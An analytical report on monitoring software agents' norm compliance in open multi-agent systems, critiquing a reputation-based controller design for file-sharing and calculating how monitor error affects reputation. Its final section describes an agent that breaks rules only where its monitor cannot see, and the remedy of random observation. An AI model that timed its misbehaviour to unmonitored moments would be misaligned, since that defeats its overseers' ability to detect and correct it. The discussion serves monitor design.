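# Observing Norm Compliance in Open Multi-Agent Systems Without Controlling the Agents

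## Norms in open systems and what counts as intrusive

A multi-agent system is a computer system in which several programs, called agents, each decide what to do and interact by exchanging messages. Some of these systems have a single maker, who can test every agent before it runs. Others accept agents from anywhere, such as a marketplace where buyers' and sellers' programs bargain, or a network where strangers' programs swap files. Since the early 1990s, researchers have asked how agents from different sources can keep to common rules when nobody can look inside them. Some approaches leave the agents alone and add an external layer that watches what they do, compares it with stated norms and turns the record into a reputation, which other agents can consult before dealing with them. *A Peer-to-Peer Normative System to Achieve Social Order* (Grizard, Vercouter and colleagues, 2007) calls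 such a layer a "non-intrusive control infrastructure".

### Open systems

In an open system, agents from different makers can enter and leave, and the operator cannot inspect or determine their internal design. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, give three marks of openness: the members' internal architectures are not public, the members need not share a common goal, and nobody can predict how they will behave and interact. The operator can therefore at best infer an agent's reasoning from its conduct. Breaking the rules can also serve an agent's own ends.

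*Regulated MAS*, by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, describes the agents in open systems as possibly "malicious or incompetent", and the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. If an agent in a file-sharing network fails to pass on other agents' queries, its maker may have wanted to save bandwidth or may have misread the protocol. Its neighbours see the same behaviour in both cases.

In an ordinary file-sharing network, there is seldom reason to worry that agents won't behave as expected because, as Grizard and colleagues point out, everyone has usually downloaded the same program from the same place. When agents come from many makers, the operator has no grounds for expecting them to behave that way.

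Noriega and colleagues treat each agent as the representative of a principal, the person or organisation that it acts for and that is responsible for it, much as a business owner remains liable for a filing prepared by an accountant. An agent's bad record may therefore reflect on a faulty program or on the principal, who can replace the program.

### Norms, and two ways to uphold them

A norm states what an agent ought, ought not or may do in a given situation, and the agent must be able to break it. For example, drivers ought to obey a speed limit of 50, but they can still drive at 90. Software agents can also be subject to norms. Crawlers are automated programs that collect web pages, for search engines among others. A website's owner can list the pages that crawlers should leave alone in a file named robots.txt, but the file by itself does not stop a crawler that ignores it. *Robots Exclusion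 Protocol* (2022), the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for these files, says that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules and that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

A website owner could block a crawler with a firewall rule that drops every packet from its address, or ask it to stay away with a robots.txt rule. Logrippo (2007), in *Normative Systems*, counts such a firewall rule as an elementary norm. The paper also remarks that "forbidden" does not seem to mean the same thing in policy languages for computer systems as it does in law, since a forbidden behaviour in a computer system is just one that will not take place. Only the robots.txt rule is a norm in the sense used here, because it leaves the crawler a choice.

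The idea that one vocabulary can cover both people and programs owes much to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot. In a 1993 passage that Logrippo reproduces, they propose treating law, computer systems and many kinds of organisation as "normative systems", meaning sets of interacting agents whose behaviour one can usefully regard as governed by norms. Artikis and colleagues note that what is the case in such a system may differ from what ought to be the case. A monitor is any component or agent that compares observed behaviour with the norms and records a verdict.

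Grizard and colleagues borrow a general form for norms from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela, in which an agent of kind F in group G ought to perform task T in situation C. To judge compliance, a monitor must establish which agent acted, whether the norm applies to that agent, whether C held at the time, and whether T happened. A speed camera that records 90 in a 50 zone settles the last point, but the verdict may still be wrong if the vehicle was an ambulance on call.

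Jones and Sergot are also usually cited for the distinction between regimentation and enforcement. Regimentation makes violations impossible, either by blocking the action or by building the norm into the agent, while enforcement leaves violations possible, then detects and responds to them. Noriega and colleagues, among others, write "regulation" instead of "enforcement", the term used here. Artikis and colleagues note that the operator of an automated auction can regiment the rule against bidding out of turn in two ways. The software can refuse to transmit the bid, or the operator can change the definition of a valid bid so that an out-of-turn bid is sent but doesn't affect the price.

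Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum use chess as an example in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*. A chess program that accepts only legal moves regiments the rules, so a player cannot move a rook like a bishop. At a physical board, the same players can make illegal moves, perhaps to distract the opponent, and a referee must notice these moves and order them back. A fallible referee will miss some. Grossi and colleagues observe that a player who keeps to the rules may then earn extra credit with the opponent, and trust starts to matter. It follows that a clean record is evidence about an agent only if the agent could have broken the rules, so even a thousand legal moves in the chess program are no evidence of a player's honesty.

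A system cannot regiment every norm, because much of what matters happens outside its control. Noriega and colleagues give the example of a bank whose software can prevent overdrafts but cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Similarly, a marketplace cannot force a seller to post the goods. Even where regimentation is possible, it can do more harm than good. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service in which the deliverer waits at the door until the addressee has opened the parcel and confirmed its condition. No damaged parcel would get through, but hardly anyone would want to use the service.

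Enforcement brings a difficulty of its own, because it adds norms. Grossi and colleagues write the relation as

Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S)),

where S is the set of norms that an institution wants to put into effect. Take away the norms that it can regiment, and the remainder needs enforcement. Enforce(X) contains the norms in X together with further norms about checking and reacting. Their example comes from organ allocation. The substantive norm bars a transplant organisation from using racial data; a check norm obliges an inspecting authority to carry out random checks every two months; a reaction norm obliges someone to fine a hospital that breaks the bar. But the inspector may fail to inspect. So the check norm needs implementing too, and the chain ends only at a level that the designer has regimented, or at one where violations go unpunished.

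Grossi and colleagues think a single level of enforcement is enough for electronic institutions, because the designer programs the enforcer and can rely on it. They concede in a footnote that this would fail if an institution hired outside agents to do its enforcing. The concession applies to open systems that ask their members to report on one another, because those members are outside agents doing part of the enforcement.

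### Who exercises control, and with what

A second distinction, in the terms of Grizard and colleagues, is between internal and external control. Under internal control, the agent itself works out what good behaviour is from some external reference. Under external control, others interpret and judge the agent's behaviour, and may interfere with it.

Whether control is internal or external to an agent does not determine whether the agent is free to violate a norm. Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in their survey for Villata's special issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), note that a designer can regiment norms inside the agent, by making them part of its decision procedure, or outside it, by ignoring a forbidden action or undoing its effects. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes agent designs that regiment norms internally,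 such as NoA, which filters out any action that would violate a norm the agent has adopted. An operator who builds all the agents can use such a design, but the operator of an open system can only recommend it to the agents' makers and cannot tell whether they complied.

The remaining option is external control, which relies on sanctions for norms that cannot be regimented. Yan and colleagues define a sanction as a negative or positive reaction to the violation of a norm or to compliance with it. They divide the process into five steps: detecting an action that a norm covers, evaluating it, choosing a sanction, applying the sanction, and later checking whether it worked. Every later step depends on detection. Alechina, Dastani and Logan note that a traffic authority can issue speeding fines only where it can observe the speed of cars.

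Sanctions are hard to apply in open systems. A fine requires someone who can make the agent pay. Grizard and colleagues reject material sanctions because such power over an agent would contradict its autonomy, and because agents in a decentralised system may run on different platforms, out of any single authority's reach. They use reputation instead. An agent's reputation score is computed from records of its past conduct. Because other agents hold this score, they can lower it without the agent's consent or cooperation. They penalise the agent by refusing to deal with it, which requires only the freedom to choose their partners. Compliance can also raise the score. In this system, two agents may hold different scores for the same third agent.

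This sanction is attractive, but it works only under certain conditions. An agent loses nothing from a lower score if it wants no further business, and it can escape the score if it can return under a new name. Noriega and colleagues say that activities should repeat and that the operator should manage participants' identities, though they list these as general conditions for a regulated system. A low score will not deter an incompetent agent that does not know it is doing wrong, but it will still warn others away if it is accurate. Reputation can therefore protect the members of a system even where it fails as an incentive, but both uses depend on an accurate record.

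### Three senses of "intrusive"

Grizard and colleagues define "non-intrusive" as imposing "no constraint on the agent's internal implementation". They don't count observing an agent's messages as intrusion, because they assume that others can observe the interaction medium (the channel that carries the messages) and because they consider communications public anyway. This definition is reasonable for an engineer who wants to admit agents of any make. But someone who hears that a monitoring system is "non-intrusive" may well expect something else, and at least three things need separate names.

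Grizard and colleagues rule out design constraints, meaning any requirement that an agent have a certain architecture or contain certain code to take part.

A system interferes with a running agent if it can block, delay or undo the agent's actions. AMELI, a software framework for electronic institutions that Grossi and colleagues discuss, pairs every agent with a "governor" that lets only permitted actions through. Because this filtering acts on the agent's actions, it can interfere heavily while leaving the agent's internals up to its maker.

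A system exposes an agent, and the people behind it, to the extent that an outside party can read what the agent sends and receives.

A system can score very differently on the three. For a file-sharing network, Grizard and colleagues imagine internet providers hosting monitors that observe the messages agents exchange. No agent's code would have to change, and the observation by itself would block nothing. But the provider would be reading its customers' traffic and checking it against a set of norms. The paper's definition counts this as non-intrusive, though most users would probably call it surveillance. Conversely, an agent with a built-in filter, of the kind Yan and colleagues describe, need not show its messages to any third party, but someone has set in advance a central part of how it decides.

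### A scale of demands on the agent

This report places the later cases on its own scale, given below. The scale orders arrangements by how much they require of an agent, from least to most.

1. Reading traffic on a shared medium. The monitor reads messages as they pass. The agent's maker does nothing and may not even know.
2. Recording at the host or tool boundary. The machine that runs the agent, or the tools that it calls, keep a log. The maker accepts a place to run or a set of tools, and the agent's own code stays as it was.
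3. Requiring instrumented code or reports. The maker adds code that emits records, or the agent has to file accounts of its own conduct or its partners'.
4. Routing actions through a gateway that can block them. The agent acts only by way of a component that may refuse.
5. Inspecting or fixing the agent's reasoning. The operator reads the agent's internal states or prescribes how it decides, and at this point the system has stopped being open in the sense defined above.

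The order is rough. A gateway may require fewer changes to an agent's code than instrumentation does, but it ranks higher because it can stop the agent. Exposure does not follow the order and can be worst at the first position, where the monitor may read everything. If two agents encrypt their messages end to end, a monitor on the medium can observe little beyond who wrote to whom and when. To check a norm about content, it would need the keys or the agents' help, which would move it higher in the order.

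Less intrusive monitoring may not always make reputation less reliable. An observer who asks for little presumably sees little, so it misses violations, misjudges some compliant acts, and produces scores that other agents should not rely on. But Artikis and colleagues write their norms solely in terms of externally observable behaviour, and for a norm of that kind (answer every query, pay within the deadline), access to the agent's reasoning may add nothing to what the messages already show. Some of the more intrusive arrangements may even yield worse evidence, since an agent that has to report on itself can lie. The cases therefore have to test whether less intrusion must mean a less reliable reputation, or whether reliability depends more on the fit between the norm and the monitor's vantage point.

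## Controller agents in a file-sharing network

The 2006 system by Grizard and colleagues is at the undemanding end of this scale. Its test case is a file-sharing network without a central index. An agent that wants a file asks its neighbours, which pass the query on to their own neighbours, and so on. Passing on a query uses processor time and doesn't benefit the agent that does it, so a selfish agent would rather send its own queries than relay others'. If many agents did this, searches would end close to where they started.

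Grizard and colleagues see their contribution as linking norms to reputation. When an agent violates a stated norm, its reputation score falls, and other agents can act on that score. They don't claim that their norm notation is new, or their reputation model, which is a single number. The main questions are therefore whether violations lower the right agents' scores and what assumptions this requires.

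### Rules and conventions

The norms come from Raimo Tuomela's theory of human communities. Tuomela defines a rule, or r-norm, as a norm that an authority has issued on behalf of a group whose members accept it by agreement, as with the laws of a state. A proper social norm, or s-norm, has no issuer. It exists because the members of a group believe they ought to act in a certain way, and each thinks the others believe it too. Queueing at a bus stop is probably an s-norm in many places.

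Detel (2008), in *On the Concept of Basic Social Norms*, sets out Tuomela's conditions for rules and for proper social norms. A rule is in force only if an authority has issued it properly and the members can learn of it from what the authority makes available. Many members must follow it, some because they think they ought to, and there must be some pressure against deviating. For a proper social norm, mutual belief takes the place of the authority, and the members expect one another to conform. Authorities punish breaches of a rule physically or economically, whereas breaches of a social norm meet with disapproval.

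Grizard and colleagues carry over the parts that a system designer can supply. An authority writes the rules and tells the agents about them, and monitors see to the sanctions. They drop the requirement that many agents actually comply, since autonomous agents may not. They write a rule as

rule(C, T, S+, S−),

which means that in context C an agent ought to do T, earning the reward S+ if it does and the penalty S− if it does not. A convention, their version of the proper social norm, is just

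convention(C, T).

It has no slots for sanctions because each of an agent's peers decides for itself how to react to a breach, so nobody can know those reactions in advance.

In Tuomela's account, an authority can impose punishments for breaking rules. Grizard and colleagues rule out material sanctions, so they use reputation to enforce both rules and conventions, although in Tuomela's terms it looks more like disapproval. The remaining difference between rules and conventions is mostly who sets the size of the reaction to a violation, and when. The issuing authority sets it in advance for a rule, while each agent chooses its own afterwards for a convention.

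### A second network on top of the first

Grizard and colleagues call the programs that share files application agents. Each has exactly one controller agent, which sees the messages that its application agent sends and receives and treats the rest of it as a black box. The controllers form a network of their own, an overlay, with the same shape as the network below it:

App_j ∈ Neighbors(App_i) ≡ Cont_j ∈ Neighbors(Cont_i).

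Two controllers are neighbours if and only if their application agents are neighbours. Each controller keeps one reputation score for each neighbour of its agent. An agent with four neighbours therefore has four scores, each held by a different controller, and no overall score.

Agents in this double network communicate in three ways. Application agents send one another queries and answers, as they would without controllers. An application agent may also ask its own controller, but no other, which rules apply and how its neighbours score. The controller judges the agent whether or not it asks. Each controller also tells neighbouring controllers when its own agent has broken or followed a rule, and asks them to adjust that agent's score.

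An agent's bad marks originate with its own controller because that controller sees both what reaches the agent and what leaves it. Suppose agent A sends a query to agent B. A's controller sees the query leave, but B would relay it over links that A's controller does not watch. Unless an answer happens to come back from beyond B, A's controller cannot tell whether B relayed the query or dropped it. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, in *Monitoring norms*, call such a monitor partial, meaning that two different courses of events can look the same to it. B's controller can tell the difference, but A will consult the score that A's controller keeps, so B's controller has to send its verdict to A's controller.

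### One query, from sending to score

The simulated network uses a simplified version of the Gnutella protocol. Every query has a unique identifier, which lets agents recognise queries they have already handled. It also has a counter, called the time to live (TTL), which limits how far it travels. An agent that receives a query lowers the counter by one and passes the query on only if the result is at least 1. A query that starts with a TTL of 2 therefore reaches the sender's neighbours and their neighbours, then stops.

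The rule that Grizard and colleagues wrote for this network comes to the following, with the names simplified:

rule(received(query, TTL, sender) ∧ TTL > 1 ∧ trusted(sender), forwarded(query, TTL − 1), S+, S−).

Suppose A is looking for a song and sends query 17, with a TTL of 2, to all its neighbours, including B. B checks its own files and answers if it has the song. The protocol requires B to relay the query with a TTL of 1 whether or not it has the song.

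Meanwhile, B's controller has seen query 17 arrive. The counter is above 1, and if the controller's score for A is the initial 0.8, A counts as trusted and the rule applies. The controller then watches for outgoing messages from B that carry query 17 with a TTL of 1. If they appear, it asks A's controller to raise B's score by 0.01, to 0.81, and if they don't, it asks for a cut of 0.02, to 0.78. A can get the new score from its own controller the next time it evaluates B as a neighbour.

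The rule as written has no deadline, so B never definitely breaks it, because B might still relay the query later. In a simulation that runs in cycles, the end of a cycle can presumably serve as the deadline. A controller on a real network would need a time limit, and a slow but honest agent could miss it.

The rule also covers relaying queries but not answering them, so an agent that never shares a file but passes on every query keeps a perfect record. Failing to share is the obvious way to take without giving in a file-sharing network, but a controller that sees only messages generally cannot tell whether an agent is withholding a file. It can tell whether an agent received a query and passed it on, because both events are messages. Grizard and colleagues chose a norm that their controllers can check from the messages they see, and this accounts for much of how well the system performs.

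The relaying rule applies only to queries from trusted senders because agents in this network sanction a bad neighbour by dropping its queries. Without this condition, each dropped query would count as a violation of the rule, and the agents imposing the sanction would lose reputation.

The exemption depends on whether the controller trusts the neighbour. If it does, a refusal counts against the agent, even when the agent has private reasons to avoid that neighbour. A cautious agent would therefore ask its controller before refusing anybody. The exemption also depends on who handed the query over, not on who first asked. In a deeper search, an innocent agent's query may reach B through a distrusted neighbour, and B is allowed to drop it. If a bad agent's query arrives through a trusted neighbour, B has to relay it. An agent is completely cut off only when all its direct neighbours have turned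 against it.

### The simulation

Grizard and colleagues tested the relaying rule on 50 application agents in PeerSim, a simulator for peer-to-peer protocols. They wrote the agents in Java and used Prolog, a logic programming language, to interpret the rules. Each agent had 2 to 5 neighbours and owned 5 to 10 files from a common set of 100. In each of the simulation's 15 cycles, every agent sent 3 to 5 queries for randomly chosen files, with a TTL of 2. Scores started at 0.8 and could range from 0 to 1. Following the rule added 0.01, and breaking it subtracted 0.02.

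For five cycles every agent behaved well. Then agent 0 began to drop half of the queries its neighbours sent it. The other agents removed a neighbour once its score fell below 0.5. They then stopped answering or relaying that neighbour's queries and stopped sending it any.

Agent 0's average score with its neighbours' controllers fell after the change. Around cycle 9 the first neighbours removed it, and the network began relaying fewer of its queries. By cycle 12 no agent considered its queries. The share of requested files that it received also began to fall at cycle 9 and reached zero at cycle 11. Agent 0 was completely isolated about seven cycles after the first dropped query.

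This clearly demonstrates that the parts work together. A program that nobody had inspected broke a stated rule, a monitor detected the violation from the program's messages alone, and the surrounding agents stopped serving the program without any central command. How much more the result shows depends on the numbers.

### Whether the numbers add up

An agent that drops half of its neighbours' queries loses 0.02 for each query it drops and gains 0.01 for each of the others, an average loss of 0.005 per query. At that rate, a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 takes 60 queries. A neighbour sends 3 to 5 queries of its own per cycle. With a TTL of 2, only these count, because a query that the neighbour relays arrives with a TTL of 1 and creates no obligation. The fall should therefore take 12 to 20 cycles, but in the reported run the first removals came after about four cycles.

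The gap is probably even wider. During the five good cycles, agent 0 should have earned 15 to 25 rewards from each neighbour's queries, which would have brought its score close to the maximum of 1. Even if an agent dropped every query, it would take 15 queries, or three to five cycles, for its score to fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

One explanation is that a violation lowers the agent's score with more than one neighbour. In the formal rule, B's controller notifies only the controller of the agent that sent the query. In their prose description, however, Grizard and colleagues have it notify the neighbours "concerned by the violation", which could mean all of them. If so, an agent with three neighbours receives about twelve verdicts per cycle in each score instead of four, and each score drops from 0.8 to 0.5 in about five cycles, which is close to what they report.

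Another possibility is that compliance earned nothing. The printed rule has the empty-set symbol in the reward slot and both the rise and the cut in the penalty slot. This looks like a mistake, because the text describes a reward of 0.01. But if the program gave no reward, the average loss would double to 0.01 per query, and the fall from 0.8 would take 6 to 10 cycles.

The score's meaning depends on which reading is correct. If only the sender's controller adjusts it, the score records only how B treated A, so B can drop everything from another neighbour and still keep a good score with A. If all the neighbouring controllers adjust it, the score is something like a local public record of B's behaviour, and it can warn A about B before B has let A down.

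The step sizes matter even more than the speed. For an agent that drops a share p of the queries it ought to relay, the average change per query is

0.01(1 − p) − 0.02p = 0.01 − 0.03p.

This is zero when p is one third. An agent that drops fewer than one query in three gains reputation on average, however long it continues. One that drops every fourth query would drift towards the top of the scale and look much like an agent that had never dropped any. If detection were imperfect, an agent could drop more queries and still gain reputation. The experiment could not show this because the simulated violator dropped half its queries, well above the one-third threshold.

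Removing the rewards might not help, because scores could then only fall. An agent that dropped 15 queries over its whole life, whether from malice or occasional crashes, would fall from 0.8 to the threshold. A designer has to decide how much misconduct good conduct can offset. Grizard and colleagues set this with two numbers and do not discuss the choice.

### One violator among fifty

Agent 0 was the only agent that broke the rule, and it did so at a fixed rate, without checking its own score or responding when its neighbours began to leave. The simulation therefore shows exclusion but does not test deterrence, although Grizard and colleagues also argue that rational agents will respect the rules more if violations damage their reputation. To test that, some of the agents would have to weigh the processor time they save by breaking the rule against the files they lose.

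With more violators, exclusion might also hurt honest agents. An agent loses a link each time it removes a neighbour, and some agents have only two. An honest agent with two bad neighbours would be isolated after removing both, unless it could find replacements, and Grizard and colleagues leave how agents find neighbours to the application. A test with one violator among 50 agents cannot show whether a network with, say, ten violators would replace the lost links or split into disconnected parts.

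Exclusion is also permanent. A removed agent receives no more queries from the neighbours that removed it, so it cannot earn its points back by relaying them. Grizard and colleagues call the exclusion irrevocable and note that they could have allowed forgiveness by letting excluded agents keep earning rewards. Permanence seems a poor choice for an open system. If agent 0 dropped queries because of a bug and its maker fixed it in cycle 13, agent 0 would still be excluded. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) points out that agents in open systems may be able to leave and return under another identity. A newcomer to this network starts at 0.8, so a cheat that changed its identity would be better off than a repaired agent that kept its own.

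Grizard and colleagues designed the system for open networks, but their simulation ran the same 50 agents from start to finish, and they list the study of agents that come and go as future work. Each agent had between two and five permanent neighbours. A fixed neighbourhood is easier to analyse, but it is also the setting that suits reputation best. Dastani and colleagues, summarising research on human groups, note that sanctions and stigma generally work in small groups that interact repeatedly, where people know who is who and can easily watch one another.

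### What the design takes for granted

The arrangement assumes that somebody can observe the interaction medium. Grizard and colleagues take the idea that communications are public from work on agent communication languages, where it means that shared conventions others can check, not the sender's private beliefs, should determine what a message commits its sender to. This is a good reason to judge agents by their messages, but it has little bearing on whether an outsider can read the traffic between two machines.

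The controllers in the experiment presumably missed nothing, because every message in a simulator is available. On the internet, an agent's access provider would be a good place for a controller, since everything the agent sends and receives over that connection passes through the provider. But if the agent relays queries over a second connection, the controller sees them arrive but not leave, and records violations that did not happen. If the agents encrypt their traffic, the controller cannot tell whether the message B sent on was query 17.

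A controller could still check this rule if messages were partly encrypted, because it needs only the identifier, the counter, and the sender and receiver of each message, not the file name. A protocol could leave those four fields readable and encrypt the rest so that only the neighbours could read it, without affecting the verdicts. The provider would learn who relays for whom but not what anybody is looking for. Grizard and colleagues do not discuss this, perhaps because their definition of intrusion excludes observation, so they see no intrusion to minimise.

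Grizard and colleagues assume that a trusted third party deploys the controllers and that the controllers are trustworthy. The design depends heavily on this assumption, because when B's controller reports a violation, A's controller lowers the score without checking the report. A corrupt controller could ruin or protect its agent's reputation. The controllers of B's other neighbours would know whether query 17 ever reached their agents, but they are neighbours of B's controller and not necessarily of A's, so A's controller would need links that the overlay does not provide in order to ask them.

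Other designs make similar assumptions. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) relies on a trustworthy third-party device to keep reputations. *Establishing Global Policies over Decentralized Online Social Networks* (2014) describes controllers that pass on every message between participants and that everyone must trust to apply the rules correctly. In that design, a company could rent out pools of well-tested controllers, and each would run on a different machine from the participant it serves, which makes tampering harder. The same separation would suit the file-sharing overlay, because an agent able to alter its own controller could give itself high ratings.

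In their conclusion, Grizard and colleagues describe the control of the agents as "completely non-intrusive and decentralised". The monitoring is spread out, with no central record of who did what, but trust is still centralised, because one party deploys all the monitors and an authority writes the rules. That party could also keep all the scores in one place, and the agents would have to trust it either way. Spreading the scores out would then reduce load and exposure, because no single controller sees more than one agent's traffic. Alechina and colleagues observe that a separate monitoring component can be a significant overhead in a large system, and here every agent that joins needs its own controller.

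The system is non-intrusive for the agent under observation, but excluding that agent depends on code inside its neighbours. The controllers don't exclude anyone themselves. The neighbours have to ask for the agent's score, compare it with a threshold and remove the agent if it falls below. Every agent in the simulation had this code. In an open system, an agent may never consult its controller, and it will then go on relaying a free rider's queries. If most agents do this, even perfectly accurate scores may have no effect.

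### The communities that nobody had simulated yet

According to the abstract, the experiments show "how communities are dynamically formed and how bad agents are socially excluded". Grizard and colleagues plot three results, all for agent 0: its average score, the number of its queries that others relayed, and the share of files that it received. These results bear on exclusion. Communities were supposed to come from conventions. Grizard and colleagues describe how that would work but say they are still implementing it.

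Letting agents set their own conventions is a sensible proposal, because no single rule suits all of them. For example, an agent looking for rare files wants a high initial time to live (TTL) for its queries, so that the search reaches further. An agent that sends many queries for common files would prefer everyone to use a low TTL, which keeps the network fast. Each agent would send its conventions to its controller, which would pass them to the neighbouring controllers, where the neighbours could look them up. The controller would then watch for breaches and report them to its own agent without changing any agent's score. The agent would decide how to respond, perhaps by keeping a second reputation for each neighbour, separate from the one based on rules. It might drop neighbours that kept offending and look for others whose habits were closer to its own. Over time, agents with the same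 preferences should become neighbours.

It is an open question whether they would, and a simulation could have helped answer it. Agents that drop neighbours must find new ones, and how they search would largely determine whether groups form and how long the network stays fragmented in the meantime. Grizard and colleagues leave this search outside the paper's scope. It is also unclear whether these conventions are social norms in Tuomela's sense, at least at first. An agent sends its controller only a list of its own preferences. The mutual belief that Tuomela requires could exist only after like-minded agents had found one another, which is the result the mechanism is meant to produce.

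Conventions would also require more work from agents' developers than rules do. A developer who wanted to take part would need to write the agent's preferences in a form that the controller can read, and add code that receives reports of breaches, keeps the second set of scores and changes neighbours accordingly. This is optional, and an agent without it could still share files, but it could not influence which community it ended up in.

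## How observation errors change a reputation score

In the simulation by Grizard and colleagues, every verdict was correct because the controllers saw every message. A monitor outside a simulator will miss some violations and sometimes record one that never happened. The effect of both kinds of error on the reputation score is easy to calculate.

Let v be an agent's violation rate, the share of occasions on which it breaks a norm that applies to it. The monitor's detection rate d is the probability that it records a violation as a violation. Its false alarm rate f is the probability that it records compliant behaviour as a violation. On any one occasion, the monitor then records a violation with probability

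p = vd + (1 − v)f.

Statisticians have long used this relation for imperfect tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other programs' output. The thresholds, waiting times and sample sizes below are this report's own calculations unless the text cites a source.

### Which agents lose their reputation

With the simulation's step sizes, the score still changes by 0.01 − 0.03p per occasion on average, but p is now the rate at which the controller records violations, which may differ from the rate at which the agent commits them. On average, the score still rises when p is below one third and falls when p is above it.

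| v | d | f | p | Average change | From a score of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.0025 | stays |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.005 | excluded after about 60 occasions |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.001 | stays |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | −0.0005 | excluded after about 600 occasions |
| 0 | any | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.002 | excluded after about 150 occasions |

If the monitor raises no false alarms, an agent that violates norms half the time still gains reputation whenever the detection rate d is below two thirds. If d is below one third, even an agent that never complies would gain reputation. An honest agent's recorded violation rate equals the false-alarm rate f, so the system drives it out once f exceeds one third.

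These are averages, and luck matters near the threshold. Good conduct cannot raise a score above 1, so a bad enough run of verdicts will eventually take any agent below 0.5 if its recorded violation rate is above zero. At a recorded rate of 25%, this takes more than ten million occasions on average. At 30%, it takes about 18,000. The effect is the same whether the recorded violations are real or false alarms, so an honest agent with an error-prone controller would also eventually be excluded, and exclusion in this network is permanent.

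If the designer instead chooses a reward of a and a penalty of b, the threshold is a/(a + b). A penalty nine times the reward puts the threshold at one tenth, but then a false alarm rate above one tenth drives out honest agents. The threshold has to lie between f and vd + (1 − v)f to keep honest agents and exclude those with violation rate v. This range is v(d − f) wide, so changing the reward and penalty can move the threshold within it, but only better observation can widen it.

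### The published run again

The first removals in the published run came after about four cycles, which is too early if only the query sender's controller updates the score. A neighbour sends at most 20 queries in four cycles, and agent 0 would have had to drop around 17 of them for its score to fall below 0.5. An agent that drops each query with probability one half has about a 0.13% chance of dropping that many, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The rewards from the good cycles make sender-only updates even less plausible, because a score between 0.95 and 1 would take 20 to 30 cycles to fall below 0.5, longer than the whole simulation.

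The speed fits better, though not perfectly, if all the neighbours' controllers record each verdict. The good cycles would then have raised every score to 1, and from there an agent with three neighbours needs about eight cycles and one with five neighbours needs about five. It is hard to settle this without the program.

### Estimating how often an agent violates

A fixed-step score drifts towards one end of its scale or the other, so nobody can read an agent's violation rate from it. An observer who keeps counts can do better. If d and f are known, the relation above gives

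v = (p − f)/(d − f),

with the observed share of recorded violations in place of p. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the same form and adds the condition that the judge must do better than guessing, which here means d > f. If d equals f, the monitor records violations at the same rate whatever the agent does, and its record is worthless.

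The difference d − f also determines how many observations the estimate needs. For a margin of error e at 95% confidence, the number is roughly

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / (e²(d − f)²).

An observer with perfect detection needs about 96 occasions to estimate a violation rate of 0.5 to within 0.1, while one with d = 0.6 and f = 0.1 needs about 350. A neighbour in the file-sharing network sends 3 to 5 queries per cycle, so a controller relying on that neighbour's queries alone would wait 19 to 32 cycles with perfect detection and 70 to 117 with the imperfect observer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies the correction's denominator as Youden's J, a standard summary of test quality, and warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small.

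So far d and f have been given. In practice somebody has to measure them by comparing the monitor's verdicts with cases where the truth is known. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how much uncertainty this adds. In the notation used here, the variance of the estimated v is about

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − v)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + v² d(1 − d)/m₁] / (d − f)²,

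where m₁ is the number of known violations in the comparison and m₀ the number of known compliant acts. More observations of the agent shrink only the first term. Suppose an operator has measured d = 0.6 and f = 0.1 on 100 cases of each kind. For v = 0.5, the margin of error then stays above 0.11 however long the monitor watches, and a margin of 0.1 takes at least 127 known cases of each kind. The operator of a file-sharing network could produce such cases by adding test agents that drop queries on a schedule it has set itself.

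Some monitors are much more accurate than the one in this example. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that the language model GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs when comparing items from different reviewers. With those error rates, the number of occasions would rise from 96 to only about 135. But the correction assumes that the rates measured on the 164 test pairs hold for all 65,704 pairs in the study.

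Lee and colleagues similarly assume that the monitor's error rates for violations and for compliant behavior are the same in use as in the test cases, though violations may be more or less common. This assumption may well fail for agents from different makers. For example, suppose a controller allows a fixed time for relaying a query, and an honest agent on a slow machine misses the limit 40% of the time. If the operator measured f = 0.1 on faster agents and d = 0.6, the correction gives this honest agent a violation rate of 0.6. A careful observer would want separate error rates for slow agents, which requires more test cases.

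### Gaps in what the monitor sees

The effect of a missed message depends on the norm. Under the relaying rule, a controller that misses the incoming query has nothing to judge, so it records nothing. If it sees the query but misses the relayed copy, it raises a false alarm, so missed outgoing messages increase f but leave d at 1. Under a rule that forbids a message, a controller that misses the forbidden message records no violation, so missed messages lower d.

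Missing whole occasions at random is the least harmful error because it causes only delay. A controller that observes a random quarter of occasions needs 384 occasions to collect its 96 observations, but its estimate is then as accurate as before. If the score changes in fixed steps, it moves at a quarter of the speed, but the threshold stays at one third.

The result changes if the agent knows where the gaps are. Suppose the controller sees 80% of occasions and the agent breaks the rule on exactly the other 20%. Every verdict is then correct, but the estimated violation rate is zero and the true rate is 0.2. More observations make the observer more confident in the wrong figure. In the file-sharing network, an agent with a second internet connection could do this by dropping every query that arrives over the connection its controller doesn't watch.

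One remedy is for the controller to watch links at random times. If the agent cannot tell when it is being watched, it cannot time its violations to avoid observation, so gaps in coverage again cause only delay. This requires a controller that can observe every link, even if only some of the time, which an access provider usually cannot do. Other designs try to infer the hidden action from what the monitor saw.

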